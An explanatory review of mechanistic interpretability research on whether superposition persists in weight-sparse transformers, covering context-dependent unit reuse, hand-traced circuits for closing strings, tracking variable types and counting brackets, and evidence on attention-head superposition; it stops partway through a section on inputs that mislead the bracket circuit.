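# Context-dependent reuse of units in weight-sparse neural networks: does superposition disappear or move?

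## What weight sparsity restricts and what it leaves free

In a weight-sparse neural network, most weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, are exactly zero. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly all weights are nonzero, and a single unit may connect to thousands of others. Researchers train weight-sparse networks mainly for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithm a network carries out from its internals. With only a few connections per unit, a person has some hope of tracing by hand how an input leads to an output.

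Superposition is the usual explanation for why dense networks are hard to trace in this way. The network represents more features than it has units, so few units have a clear meaning of their own. Weight-sparse networks are plainly easier to interpret, but it remains unsettled whether superposition has disappeared from them or moved to places that a limit on weights does not reach. The limit restricts the number of connections but not what they carry, so a unit with four connections can still represent one thing in one context and something else in another.

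### Features, superposition and polysemantic units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "inside a nested list" in a model of Python code. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. They still wanted to exclude mixtures such as "cat plus car", which looks like a blend of two features, cat and car. This exclusion will matter whenever one unit is used for two things.

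A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition means representing or computing more features than there are units, by letting features share units. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more than m features must let some directions overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it, an effect called interference.

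Elhage and colleagues showed that a very small network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers h = Wx, then approximates the original features as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stores only the two most important features when every feature is always present. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four as two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom present together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and the ReLU and a negative bias together filter out small amounts of interference. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

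The antipodal pair is the simplest way to put two features on one unit. Let h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) returns x₁ and ReLU(−h) returns x₂, as long as at most one feature is present. If both equal 1, h is 0 and both outputs are 0. The scheme suits features that never occur together, and the toy networks did place such features in opposite directions.

A polysemantic unit is not by itself proof of superposition. Suppose two features share two neurons, with the first feature writing (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so half the sum of the neurons recovers the first feature exactly and half the difference recovers the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore defines superposition by directions rather than neurons. Features are in superposition when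 their directions overlap and a single decoder from a stated class still recovers each feature to a stated tolerance. The class of decoder makes a large difference. For two features on one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance as the features become rarer, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each coordinate of that vector is a residual channel. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with an input matrix, and writes to it by adding its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*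 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that works on each token separately, typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has channels. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by the count in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), a hundred times as many neurons as there are channels have already written to the stream, and as many again have yet to read from it. Multiplying the output matrix of one component by the input matrix of a later one gives virtual weights, which describe the total direct effect of the first on the second through the stream. Some virtual weights are useful to the model, while others, called interference weights, are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour and exist only because components have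 to share a narrow stream.

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the channels it reads, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes the result back to some channels. Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes three short vectors at every position: a query q, a key k and a value v. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the key to a label and the value to the content behind it. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns these scores into shares Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. It then writes the sum of the values, weighted by these shares, to position i. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are fixed after training, but the head recomputes the shares for every input.

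### The models of Gao and colleagues

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of this kind on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which came out in November 2025 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens.

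At each training step, a standard optimiser, AdamW, updates the weights. The training code then sets all but the largest entries, by magnitude, in each weight matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The gradients stay dense, so a weight that has been set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the fraction of weights kept falls gradually to its target over the first half of training. The number of nonzero weights is called the weight L0. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. Others are less sparse. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report that the model they tested has about 99% zeros, or 1 nonzero weight in 100.

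The limit also covers biases and token embeddings. The one exception is a dense table of which tokens tend to follow which. The model adds the table's entries directly to its final output. Gao and colleagues included it so that the sparse part of the network would not have to store token-pair frequencies. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel, to stop units from becoming permanently inactive.

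The models of Gao and colleagues also limit activations, but much less strictly than weights. At each location where components read, compute or write, the models keep the quarter of activations with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. Activation sparsity is the share of unit activations that are zero on a given input. Unlike a zero weight, which stays zero on every input, a zero activation may become large on the next token. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) relies on activation sparsity instead of weight sparsity, introducing a language model that keeps only the strongest activations in each MLP, and reports highly monosemantic neurons.

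OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes that if a network has many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, its computations should be disentangled. Gao and colleagues reason that a neuron that can read from or write to only a few channels has little scope for spreading one concept over many of them. In the pentagon, for example, superposition takes more nonzero writes than giving each feature its own channel. With one corner on an axis, one feature writes to a single channel and the other four write to both, which makes nine writes, whereas five separate channels would need five.

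An antipodal pair puts two features on one channel, which takes two writes and two reads, the same as giving each feature its own channel. A weight limit therefore doesn't discourage putting two features on the same unit in the way it discourages spreading one feature over several units, which uses more weights. It does weaken the motive for sharing, because a designer can add channels without adding nonzero weights. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model and held the weight L0 fixed, both its capability and its interpretability improved.

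They measured interpretability by circuit size. They defined a node as a neuron, an attention channel, or a read or write of a residual channel, and an edge as one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges. They wrote 20 small test tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one task, the model should choose a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`.

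For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. This requires ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation, or a weight, with zero or its average to see what depends on it. They used the average, fixing each deleted node at its mean activation over the training text, so that it keeps its typical contribution but carries no information about the current input. Each node has an adjustable number that switches it on above zero and off below. An optimiser tunes these numbers to keep both the task loss and the count of surviving nodes low. Because a switch has no useful gradient, the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The same switch settings apply to all prompts of a task and all token positions. The surviving nodes and the edges between them form the pruned circuit. Its size is the number of edges, averaged over tasks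 as a geometric mean.

On this measure, the weight-sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss, at any given level of task performance. The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, since performance on the task collapsed when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit. This is strong evidence that single behaviours occupy small, separable parts of the network. However, weight-sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of similar ability.

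The measure is less informative about what individual units mean, because each pruning run covers only one task. Two tasks may each have a tiny circuit but share a channel that carries different features in each. Gao and colleagues report that in their more complex circuits, concepts are "still smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though much less than in dense models. They also call mean ablation an imperfect test of faithfulness, the degree to which a pruned circuit works the way the whole network does.

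### What lies outside the limit

Neither limit applies directly to the residual stream. Gao and colleagues restrict what each component reads and writes, and they note that this does not directly make the stream sparse. An 8-layer model has an attention part and an MLP part in every layer, so 16 components write to the stream besides the embedding. If each wrote to a random quarter of the channels, only about 1 channel in 100 would remain untouched by the end. Two layers can also use the same channel for different purposes. This leaves room for cross-layer superposition, in which features overlap or are spread across several layers and do not appear separately in any single layer.

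Virtual weights, the direct effects of one neuron on another, are denser than the real weights for a similar reason. If the nonzero weights fell at random, with 2,048 channels and 1 weight in 100 nonzero, a neuron would write to about 20 channels and a later neuron would read from about 20, and the chance that they shared at least one would be roughly 18%. The virtual weights would then be about 18 times as dense as the real ones. At 1 weight in 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.2%, still twice the density of the real weights. Trained weights do not fall at random, so these figures give no more than an order of magnitude, but they suggest that much of the untangling depends on how strict the sparsity limit is.

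Weight sparsity also leaves attention patterns unrestricted. Gao and colleagues keep the matrices that produce queries, keys and values sparse, but the attention shares Aᵢⱼ are not weights, and no rule limits how many of them are large. The effective connection from one token to another is the share multiplied by the head's output and value matrices, so it changes with the input even though the weights are fixed. The same value channel can deliver a variable's name at one position and its type at another, depending on where the head attends and what earlier layers have written there.

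The weight limit does not restrict how much information each connection carries, and a connection that carries a number can convey more than a yes or a no. To see how far their circuits depend on this, Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in the pruned circuits with a step function that has two possible values, then measured how much worse the circuits performed. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, but some features needed more than two values. One node, for example, takes three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Tightening the weight limit made circuits smaller. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total model size, a tighter limit generally also made circuits harder to reduce to two values. This may be because a network with fewer connections sends more information through each one.

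The last of these freedoms matters most here, that nothing in the training procedure ties a unit to one meaning across all inputs. Every surviving weight takes part in the computation on every input, unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, where the context selects which weights run. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Gao and colleagues checked some of their nodes on the whole range of training text and found that only some of those were exactly monosemantic.

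### One channel, two features and a flag

In context-dependent reuse, one unit represents different features on different inputs, and another signal indicates which feature it represents. An invented example shows that this takes only a few components, though nobody has found this exact circuit in a trained model.

Let a and b be two features with values between 0 and 1. A flag g marks the context: a occurs only when g = 1, and b only when g = 0. One might think of a as a property that matters only inside strings, and of b as one that matters only outside them. Both write to the same residual channel, c = a + b. Two neurons then read the channel together with the flag:

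- ReLU(c + g − 1) recovers a
- ReLU(c − g) recovers b

When g = 1, b is absent and c equals a. The first neuron gives ReLU(a), which is a, and the second gives ReLU(a − 1), which is 0. When g = 0, a is absent and c equals b, so the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives b. In both cases the neurons recover the value that is present exactly.

It works only while the rule about contexts holds. If a = b = 1 and g = 1, the channel holds 2 and the neurons give 2 and 1, so cross-talk doubles the reading of a. The error is arguably worse when b = 1 alone and g = 1, because the neurons then give 1 and 0, the same output as for a alone.

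This arrangement counts as superposition under the definition of Shi and colleagues, because two channels, c and g, hold three features, the directions of a and b coincide completely, and one decoder with ReLUs recovers everything. It differs from ordinary superposition in how the network keeps the features from being confused. Ordinary superposition relies on overlapping features rarely occurring together, gives each feature a direction at least slightly its own, and uses the same readout on every input. With reuse, the features can be arbitrarily common as long as each keeps to its context, but no decoder could tell them apart without the flag. The channel therefore lacks what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, the property that the meaning of a feature does not depend on the values of others. Someone inspecting the network cannot interpret a reading of c = 0.7 without knowing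 g.

Redundancy can look like superposition but is harmless. Two units carry the same feature, for instance because a later layer amplifies what an earlier layer wrote. There are then more units than features, and neither unit changes its meaning. Gao and colleagues test for redundancy by replacing one unit's activation with a rescaled copy of the other's. If the loss hardly rises, the replaced unit added nothing new. They warn that rescaling too freely can hide superposition, since it may merge two units that agree on one task's inputs but differ elsewhere.

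A single abstract feature with many uses is harder to distinguish from reuse. A channel for "inside a string" may help to choose a closing quote in one place and to suppress indentation in another. Its effects differ by context, but a single description covers every case in which it is active. However, on the loosest definition of a feature, as any function of the input, any reused channel can also be correctly described as carrying the single feature "a or b". A better test is whether the components that use the channel c also read the flag g. If components use c without reading g, the network treats "a or b" as a single property, and the channel is arguably monosemantic. If every component that uses c also reads g, the union plays no part in the computation, and a and b are two features on a shared unit.

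Storage alone gives no reason for a network with few weights to do this. But suppose a and b both need the same processing, a chain of m edges that turns each into some result, again between 0 and 1. The network can build the chain twice, or build it once, send both features through it and use the flag to separate the results at the end. If the flag already exists for other purposes, the nonzero parameters are as follows.

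| | One shared chain | Two separate chains |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a and b | 2 | 2 |
| Processing | m | 2m |
| Reading the two results | 2 | 2 |
| Reading the flag | 2 | 0 |
| Bias of −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | m + 7 | 2m + 4 |

Both designs need the same connections from the two reading neurons onward, so the table leaves these out. At m = 3, each design uses 10 parameters. Above that, sharing uses fewer parameters than separate channels, with 17 against 24 at m = 10. With no processing (m = 0), sharing uses 7 and separate channels use 4. If the network has to build a flag specially, and this takes f parameters, the break-even point moves from 3 to 3 + f, but one flag can serve many pairs of features.

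A weight limit can therefore encourage reuse as well as discourage it. Ordinary superposition saves dimensions, which are scarce in a dense network. In a weight-sparse network, connections are scarce, and reusing units saves connections when two features need the same processing in different contexts. Longer shared processing saves more connections, so reuse should be more likely in longer computations than in simple detectors. Training may still fail to find such a solution, or the harm from cross-talk may outweigh the benefit.

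Pruning could easily overlook it. Take a task whose prompts all have g = 1, and suppose that g averages 0.5 over the training text. If the optimiser deletes the flag, mean ablation freezes it at 0.5, and the first neuron computes ReLU(a − 0.5), which is 0.5 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0. The signal is half as strong, but the procedure of Gao and colleagues rescales the pruned model's final output, which can make up for the loss. Because the optimiser minimises the number of nodes, it will probably leave the flag out. The remaining circuit is small and performs the task, but in it c appears to carry only a.

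## Closing a string and tracking a variable: fixed roles and roles assigned by attention

The circuit with the flag is invented, so the evidence has to come from trained models. Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day of work on each. One closes a string with the right kind of quote, and each of its components does the same job on every prompt of the task. Another tracks the type of a variable. In that circuit, an attention head selects a token on each input, and what a channel delivers depends on which token the head selects.

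### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The prompts in this task come in pairs that differ only in the opening quote. That quote is part of the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to end the string with the matching `")` or `')`.

The embeddings of the two opening tokens write to two different residual channels. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels into a quote detector (channel 985), which is positive on both tokens, and a quote-type classifier (channel 460), which is positive on double quotes and negative on single quotes. In layer 10, attention head 82 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token always has the same positive query, so it attends to the earlier token where the detector is positive. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token, where a positive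 value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

In an idealised case, the key is 1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, the value is +1 or −1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and the query is a constant β. In a text of 256 tokens, the opening quote receives a share of e^β / (e^β + 255) of the attention, which is 0.99 at β = 10 and 0.37 at β = 5. The output's magnitude equals this share, and its sign is always correct because tokens with a value of 0 can shrink the output but can't change its sign. The sign would still be correct even if pruning removed the key and the head averaged over all tokens.

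In idealised form, the detector and the classifier give (1, 1) for a double quote and (1, −1) for a single quote, the same perpendicular pair used earlier as an example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. The neurons are polysemantic if the features are "double quote" and "single quote", but each carries exactly one feature if the features are "there is an opening quote here" and "which kind it is". The second description fits the network better, because the detector determines where head 82 attends and the classifier determines what it copies.

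The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components (the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that, with so few connections, someone could work out this circuit without any prompts from the task. The other 32 edges may still matter on other inputs.

Gao and colleagues checked two parts of this account on the whole range of training text. First, they held the query constant. The loss rose by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), about 18% of the increase of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ nats when they set the head's output to zero. This justifies treating the query as constant in this task, but the head may also have some minor use in which the query varies.

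They also looked at what the head writes to residual channel 83. Across the training text, this node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere, so its meaning on the task holds generally. However, they describe the node as cherry-picked, and other nodes in the models have less clear meanings.

The two steps don't explain why the signal disappears once the string has closed, since the opening quote is still in the context and the query is still nearly constant. Closing quotes may also attract attention and carry values of the opposite sign, so that the contributions of the opening and closing quotes cancel. This would need connections that the task circuit leaves out. So even here, the task shows only part of what the components do, although the part it leaves out seems to belong to the same feature.

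### Tracking the type of a variable

In the second task, a variable called `current` starts as either an empty set (`set()`) or an empty string (`""`). When the name appears again, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the line that creates the variable, so the model has to get the type from that line. In ordinary code it also has to find the right line, since there may be several variables.

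The circuit tracks the variable's type with two attention heads. In layer 4, head 73 attends to recent tokens and copies the embedding of `current` into the `set()` or `""` token through value channel 8, so that token carries both the variable's name and its type. In layer 6, head 26 uses the embedding of `current` as both query and key. When the name appears again, the head attends to the earlier token that carries it and copies the type to the last position.

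Head 73 can find recent tokens even though most of these models have no positional embeddings, which transformers usually use to represent each token's position. Gao and colleagues noticed that the values of some key channels grow steadily through the text, which makes later tokens score higher. Such a channel carries its information in the size of its value, so it is one of the nodes that would lose the most information if limited to two values.

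The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels, which together have 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues call it only partly interpretable and think it may be difficult to understand without prompts from the task. In their summary for a wider audience, they call the behaviour variable binding and say that their partial explanations still predict what the model does.

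The number of edges only partly explains why the variable circuit is harder. It has 100 edges for seven components, or about 14 each, while the string circuit has 41 for four, or about 10 each. This comparison is rough because the two counts cover different kinds of component. A larger difference seems to be that head 82's target is always an opening quote, while head 26's target is whichever name is at the current position.

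### Why the weight limit does not reach the attention pattern

Leaving out normalisation and the limit on activations, a head's output at position t is

output_t = Σ_s A_ts W_O W_V x_s

where x_s is the residual stream at an earlier position s, or at t itself. The matrix W_V reads the stream into the head's value channels, and W_O writes the result back. The weight limit applies to these two fixed matrices, but not to A_ts, the share of its attention that position t gives to position s on the current input.

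With 2,048 residual channels and 16 value channels, W_V has 32,768 entries for each head. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero after training, each head's W_V has about 33 nonzero entries on average. The attention pattern A has one entry for each pair of positions in which s does not come after t. For a text of 256 tokens, that makes 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 entries, slightly more than the total number in W_V, and all of them may be nonzero.

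Every activation changes with the input, but an attention share also multiplies another signal. A neuron's activation reaches the next component through fixed weights, so the neuron doesn't escape the weight limit just because its activation varies. A value reaches another position through fixed weights multiplied by A_ts, so for any given input the shares act as a second set of weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, separate the fixed weights from the share when they measure how strongly a head connects a feature at one position to a feature at another. They multiply the two features' activations by the attention share, which depends on the input, and by a number that depends only on W_O and W_V.

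The weight limit restricts attention indirectly, through the sparse matrices that produce the queries and keys. A few dozen weights cannot produce every possible pattern. In the string circuit the query is constant, so the score depends only on s, and 256 keys determine all 32,896 shares. Knowing what the key detects is therefore enough to work out the pattern.

The variable circuit has no such shortcut. Its scores depend on whether two positions carry the same name, so each pair of positions may have its own score. The rule "attend to the token with this name" takes few weights to implement, but it connects different tokens in every program. The weights may be quite readable here, but they contain only the rule, not the connections it makes on a given input.

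### Telling variable binding from superposition

Suppose a program defines two variables, `current = set()` and `total = ""`. In an idealised version of the circuit, one channel holds the name (+1 for `current`, −1 for `total`) and another holds the type (+1 for a set, −1 for a string). After the first head has copied the names, the `set()` token holds (+1, +1) and the `""` token holds (−1, −1).

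When `current` comes up again, the second head has a query of β, which gives a score of β at `set()` and −β at `""`. Leaving out all other tokens, the type that it copies is

(e^β − e^−β) / (e^β + e^−β) = tanh β

or 0.995 at β = 3. When `total` comes up instead, the query is −β and the output is −0.995. The same value channel, with the same weights, has delivered "set" in one case and "string" in the other. If the first head fails to copy the names, both tokens get a score of 0 and the output is 0, halfway between the two types.

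This is variable binding. The channel has a fixed role, which is to carry the type of the variable at the current position, and only the content changes. Later layers can choose between `.add` and `+=` without knowing which variable it was. In the circuit with the flag, by contrast, the shared channel can't be interpreted without knowing the context. A value channel would show context-dependent reuse if it carried a type at some positions and a name at others, and later components checked another signal to tell which. Attention makes such reuse easy to build, but the circuit that Gao and colleagues describe doesn't show it.

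The names are less clear-cut than the types. The second head has to compare names, but 16 channels allow only 16 perpendicular directions, and the models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. If many of these tokens can be names, their codes must overlap. If each name has a random code of +1s and −1s, two different names have the same code 1 time in 16 with four channels and 1 time in 65,536 with 16 channels. With 16 channels, a match scores 16, while a mismatch typically scores between −4 and 4. The softmax, which turns scores into shares, then suppresses most of the difference between a small mismatch and a large one. This would be ordinary superposition, with the softmax in the role of the ReLU, and it can fit into very few weights.

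The task can't show whether this happens, because the name in it is always `current`. A companion task is a better test because the name varies between pairs of prompts. The choice of ablation also matters there. Activation patching, a common method, replaces an activation with its value from the other prompt in the pair. Both prompts contain the same name, so patching doesn't change it and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for using mean ablation, which does remove the name.

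Some evidence on names and binding comes from dense models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into low-dimensional parts, and identifies such parts for binding in large language models. This is what we would expect if binding has its own channels or directions.

Another overlap is possible when the first head copies the embedding of `current` into the `set()` token. If the copy uses the same residual channels as a token's own embedding, those channels mean "this token is `current`" at one position and "this token gives `current` its value" at another. The model would then be reusing the channels, with position as the context. This might do little harm, because the token `current` carries no type of its own. Attention to it would dilute the answer without changing it, much as attention to ordinary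 tokens does in the string circuit. But a component that needed to distinguish the two meanings would also have to read something else, such as the rest of the token's embedding.

### One head with several behaviours

Researchers had already found attention heads in dense models that change their behaviour with the context. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a head that does different things in different parts of the same prompt. Later tests used prompts that each brought out one of that head's behaviours, and showed that several of its attention patterns affect the model's predictions.

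Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a particularly clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. Earlier work had described one of its heads as measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, the head also joins the two parts of a year, attending from `776` to `1` in 1776, and the parts of long words, such as `ability` and `interpret`. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours differ in more than their tokens. Most of the examples they examined showed one of the three, but they could not have guessed from the examples that the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 and not for later ones.

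An attention head can have several behaviours without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes in a single direction, so if it has two meanings, something else must indicate which one applies. A head writes in many directions, so it can write each behaviour's result in a different direction, and later components can distinguish the results using only that head's output. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 works this way.

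The distinction matters for weight-sparse models because their nodes are single channels, and the string circuit uses only one query-key channel and one value channel of head 82. The head's other channels may do something unrelated while each channel still has one meaning. But the channels are not fully independent, because a head applies one attention pattern to all its value channels. When head 82 attends to an opening quote, it also copies whatever its other value channels hold at that token. For two behaviours to share the head without interference, the value channels of each should be near zero at the tokens the other attends to. The attended token then also determines which channels carry a signal, so the network needs no separate flag.

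A head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps with multiple-choice questions looks more like variable binding. Luger and colleagues found that it also copies relevant content in other settings, such as sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. Different features are active in each setting, and they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The head's key matrix maps them close together, so features for "correct answer" and those that mark other relevant content have much the same effect. By contrast, when the line-width head responds to years, the features with the strongest links are all about years. Luger and colleagues guess that the multiple-choice head has one general role, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description of the role precise enough to test on every example.

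Heads in dense models also depend on what earlier heads have written, as head 26 depends on head 73. In both cases, what an earlier head writes at a token can have little to do with the token itself. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the seemingly unrelated word "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features about Zambia at the position of "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

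### Features spread over several heads

Attention-head superposition usually refers to the opposite arrangement, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed a first toy example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained small one-layer transformers on patterns such as "if token 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if token 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that simply attends to token 0 can't produce both answers, because what it copies doesn't depend on the token it attends from. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

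Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation, in which two heads can handle a large number of such patterns without any error. One head always attends to the current token and predicts 4 after token 1 and 5 after token 2. The other attends to token 0 if it is present and adds nothing. If token 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added, so the prediction remains only if token 0 came earlier. The heads in the trained models had less cleanly separated roles, but the researchers were no longer sure that superposition was the right name for it. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* proposes a different cause. In its toy task, what the model should copy from one token depends on other tokens that the head isn't attending to, which leads several heads to combine their outputs.

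A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closer to weight-sparse networks. The researchers generated five true heads, each with its own attention patterns and output-value matrix, and trained a model with two heads to imitate all five. When the output-value matrices were sparse, the five heads formed a regular geometric figure, like features in ordinary superposition. When the matrices were dense, they tended not to. A limit on nonzero weights makes these matrices sparse, so it could favour this kind of superposition. But the toy model also had too few heads for its task, whereas the models of Gao and colleagues have many small heads, which removes much of the pressure towards superposition.

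Small trained transformers show the same effect when heads are scarce. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains a transformer to solve several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task gets its own pair, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. With three heads for two tasks, one head is negative for the first task and positive for the second, and the other two heads compensate.

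For language models, the evidence for attention-head superposition is mostly statistical. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, began as a search for a real example but lists finding one as future work. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature for questions that start with "Which", to which three heads each contribute more than 10% of the variance. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for attention layers whose features may each draw on several heads. When they tied every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as a moderate reason to believe in attention-head superposition. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank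 Sparse Decomposition* (2025), about 25% of the units that a similar method learned were spread over several heads.

Such results depend on the method that finds the features. A method may combine two heads into one feature because the network combines them, or only because doing so reduces the method's error. Luger and colleagues ask for stronger evidence: a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear across a few heads together. As of May 2026, they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

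Researchers also disagree about what it means when many heads take part in one behaviour. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally" when the name has come up before. To change the behaviour, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Gao and colleagues attribute the lack of simple attention circuits in this line of work to superposition across heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. So at least part of the spread looks like redundancy rather than superposition.

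They also found that a single head may attend to the same token for several reasons. After "Aunt Mary", the heads give a token a higher score if it follows "Mary" and, independently, if it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The two contributions add up with little interaction. A circuit that seems to have one rule for where to attend may therefore have several, and a task can't distinguish them if they always pick the same token. The variable circuit has the same problem, because in a short program "the token that carries the name `current`" and "the most recent `set()` or `""`" may well be the same token.

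*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* questions whether the head is the right unit at all, since a computation may only become recognisable after the outputs of several heads have been added in the residual stream. This question is also open for the weight-sparse models. Their circuits identify the channels a task needs, but nobody has yet shown whether a feature is spread over several heads across the full range of text.

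### What smaller heads may change

Most of Gao and colleagues' models have heads of only 16 channels. They say that small heads seem to be more monosemantic, with some loss of speed, but they describe this as anecdotal and do not measure how many meanings a head has at different sizes.

If a layer has 2,048 value channels, heads of 64 channels give it 32 attention patterns, while heads of 16 channels give it 128. With the smaller heads, fewer channels have to share a pattern, so two unrelated behaviours should be less likely to end up in the same head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) makes a related argument about queries and keys, that dividing the comparisons among many small heads limits interference when the residual stream is narrow for what it has to hold. But a head with too few channels cannot represent the comparison it needs. A head that matches variable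 names would reach this limit sooner than one that only has to detect an opening quote.

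## Counting brackets: one channel written by two layers

The third circuit that Gao and colleagues traced by hand contains a residual channel that two attention layers write to. This could mean that a feature is in cross-layer superposition, or only that the second layer repeats what the first wrote. They tested directly which was true.

The task is to close a Python list. The model should continue `values = [5, 3, 11` with `]` and `values = [[5, 3, 11` with `]]`. In the second case, a single `]` would also be correct Python if another row followed. But the tokeniser has a separate token for `],`, so a plain `]` is unlikely to come before another row.

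### From brackets to a threshold

The embedding of the token `[` writes to three residual channels, 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, attention head 125 adds the three together in a single value channel, which then works as an open-bracket detector. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are the same at every token, so it attends equally to everything it has seen. What it writes to residual channel 1249 is therefore the average of the detector over the text so far. If the detector gives 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, a text of n tokens with k open brackets gives

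c = k / n

In a prompt of 10 tokens, c is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a nested one.

Head 80 in layer 4 turns this number into a yes or a no. It reads channel 1249 as its query, and it has an attention sink, a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax that lets a head attend to almost nothing. Take an idealised case with one token to attend to, a key of 1, a query of βc and a sink of σ. The token's share of the attention is

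e^βc / (e^βc + e^σ) = 1 / (1 + e^(σ − βc))

With β = 100 and σ = 15, the share is 0.007 at c = 0.1 and 0.993 at c = 0.2. The head writes the result to channel 1079, which is positive only inside nested lists and makes `]]` more likely. The embedding of the last token does not affect this computation.

Gao and colleagues call the value in channel 1249 the nesting depth. The mechanism suggests a slightly different description, the share of tokens so far that are open brackets. The two descriptions agree on ordinary prompts of similar length but differ on exactly the inputs the model gets wrong.

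### Two ways to mislead the model

The simpler attack adds an unrelated bracket before the list. When a flat list follows the comment `# Don't get distracted: [`, the model closes the list with `]]`. A bracket in a comment affects the average in the same way as one that opens a list, so k is 2 instead of 1.

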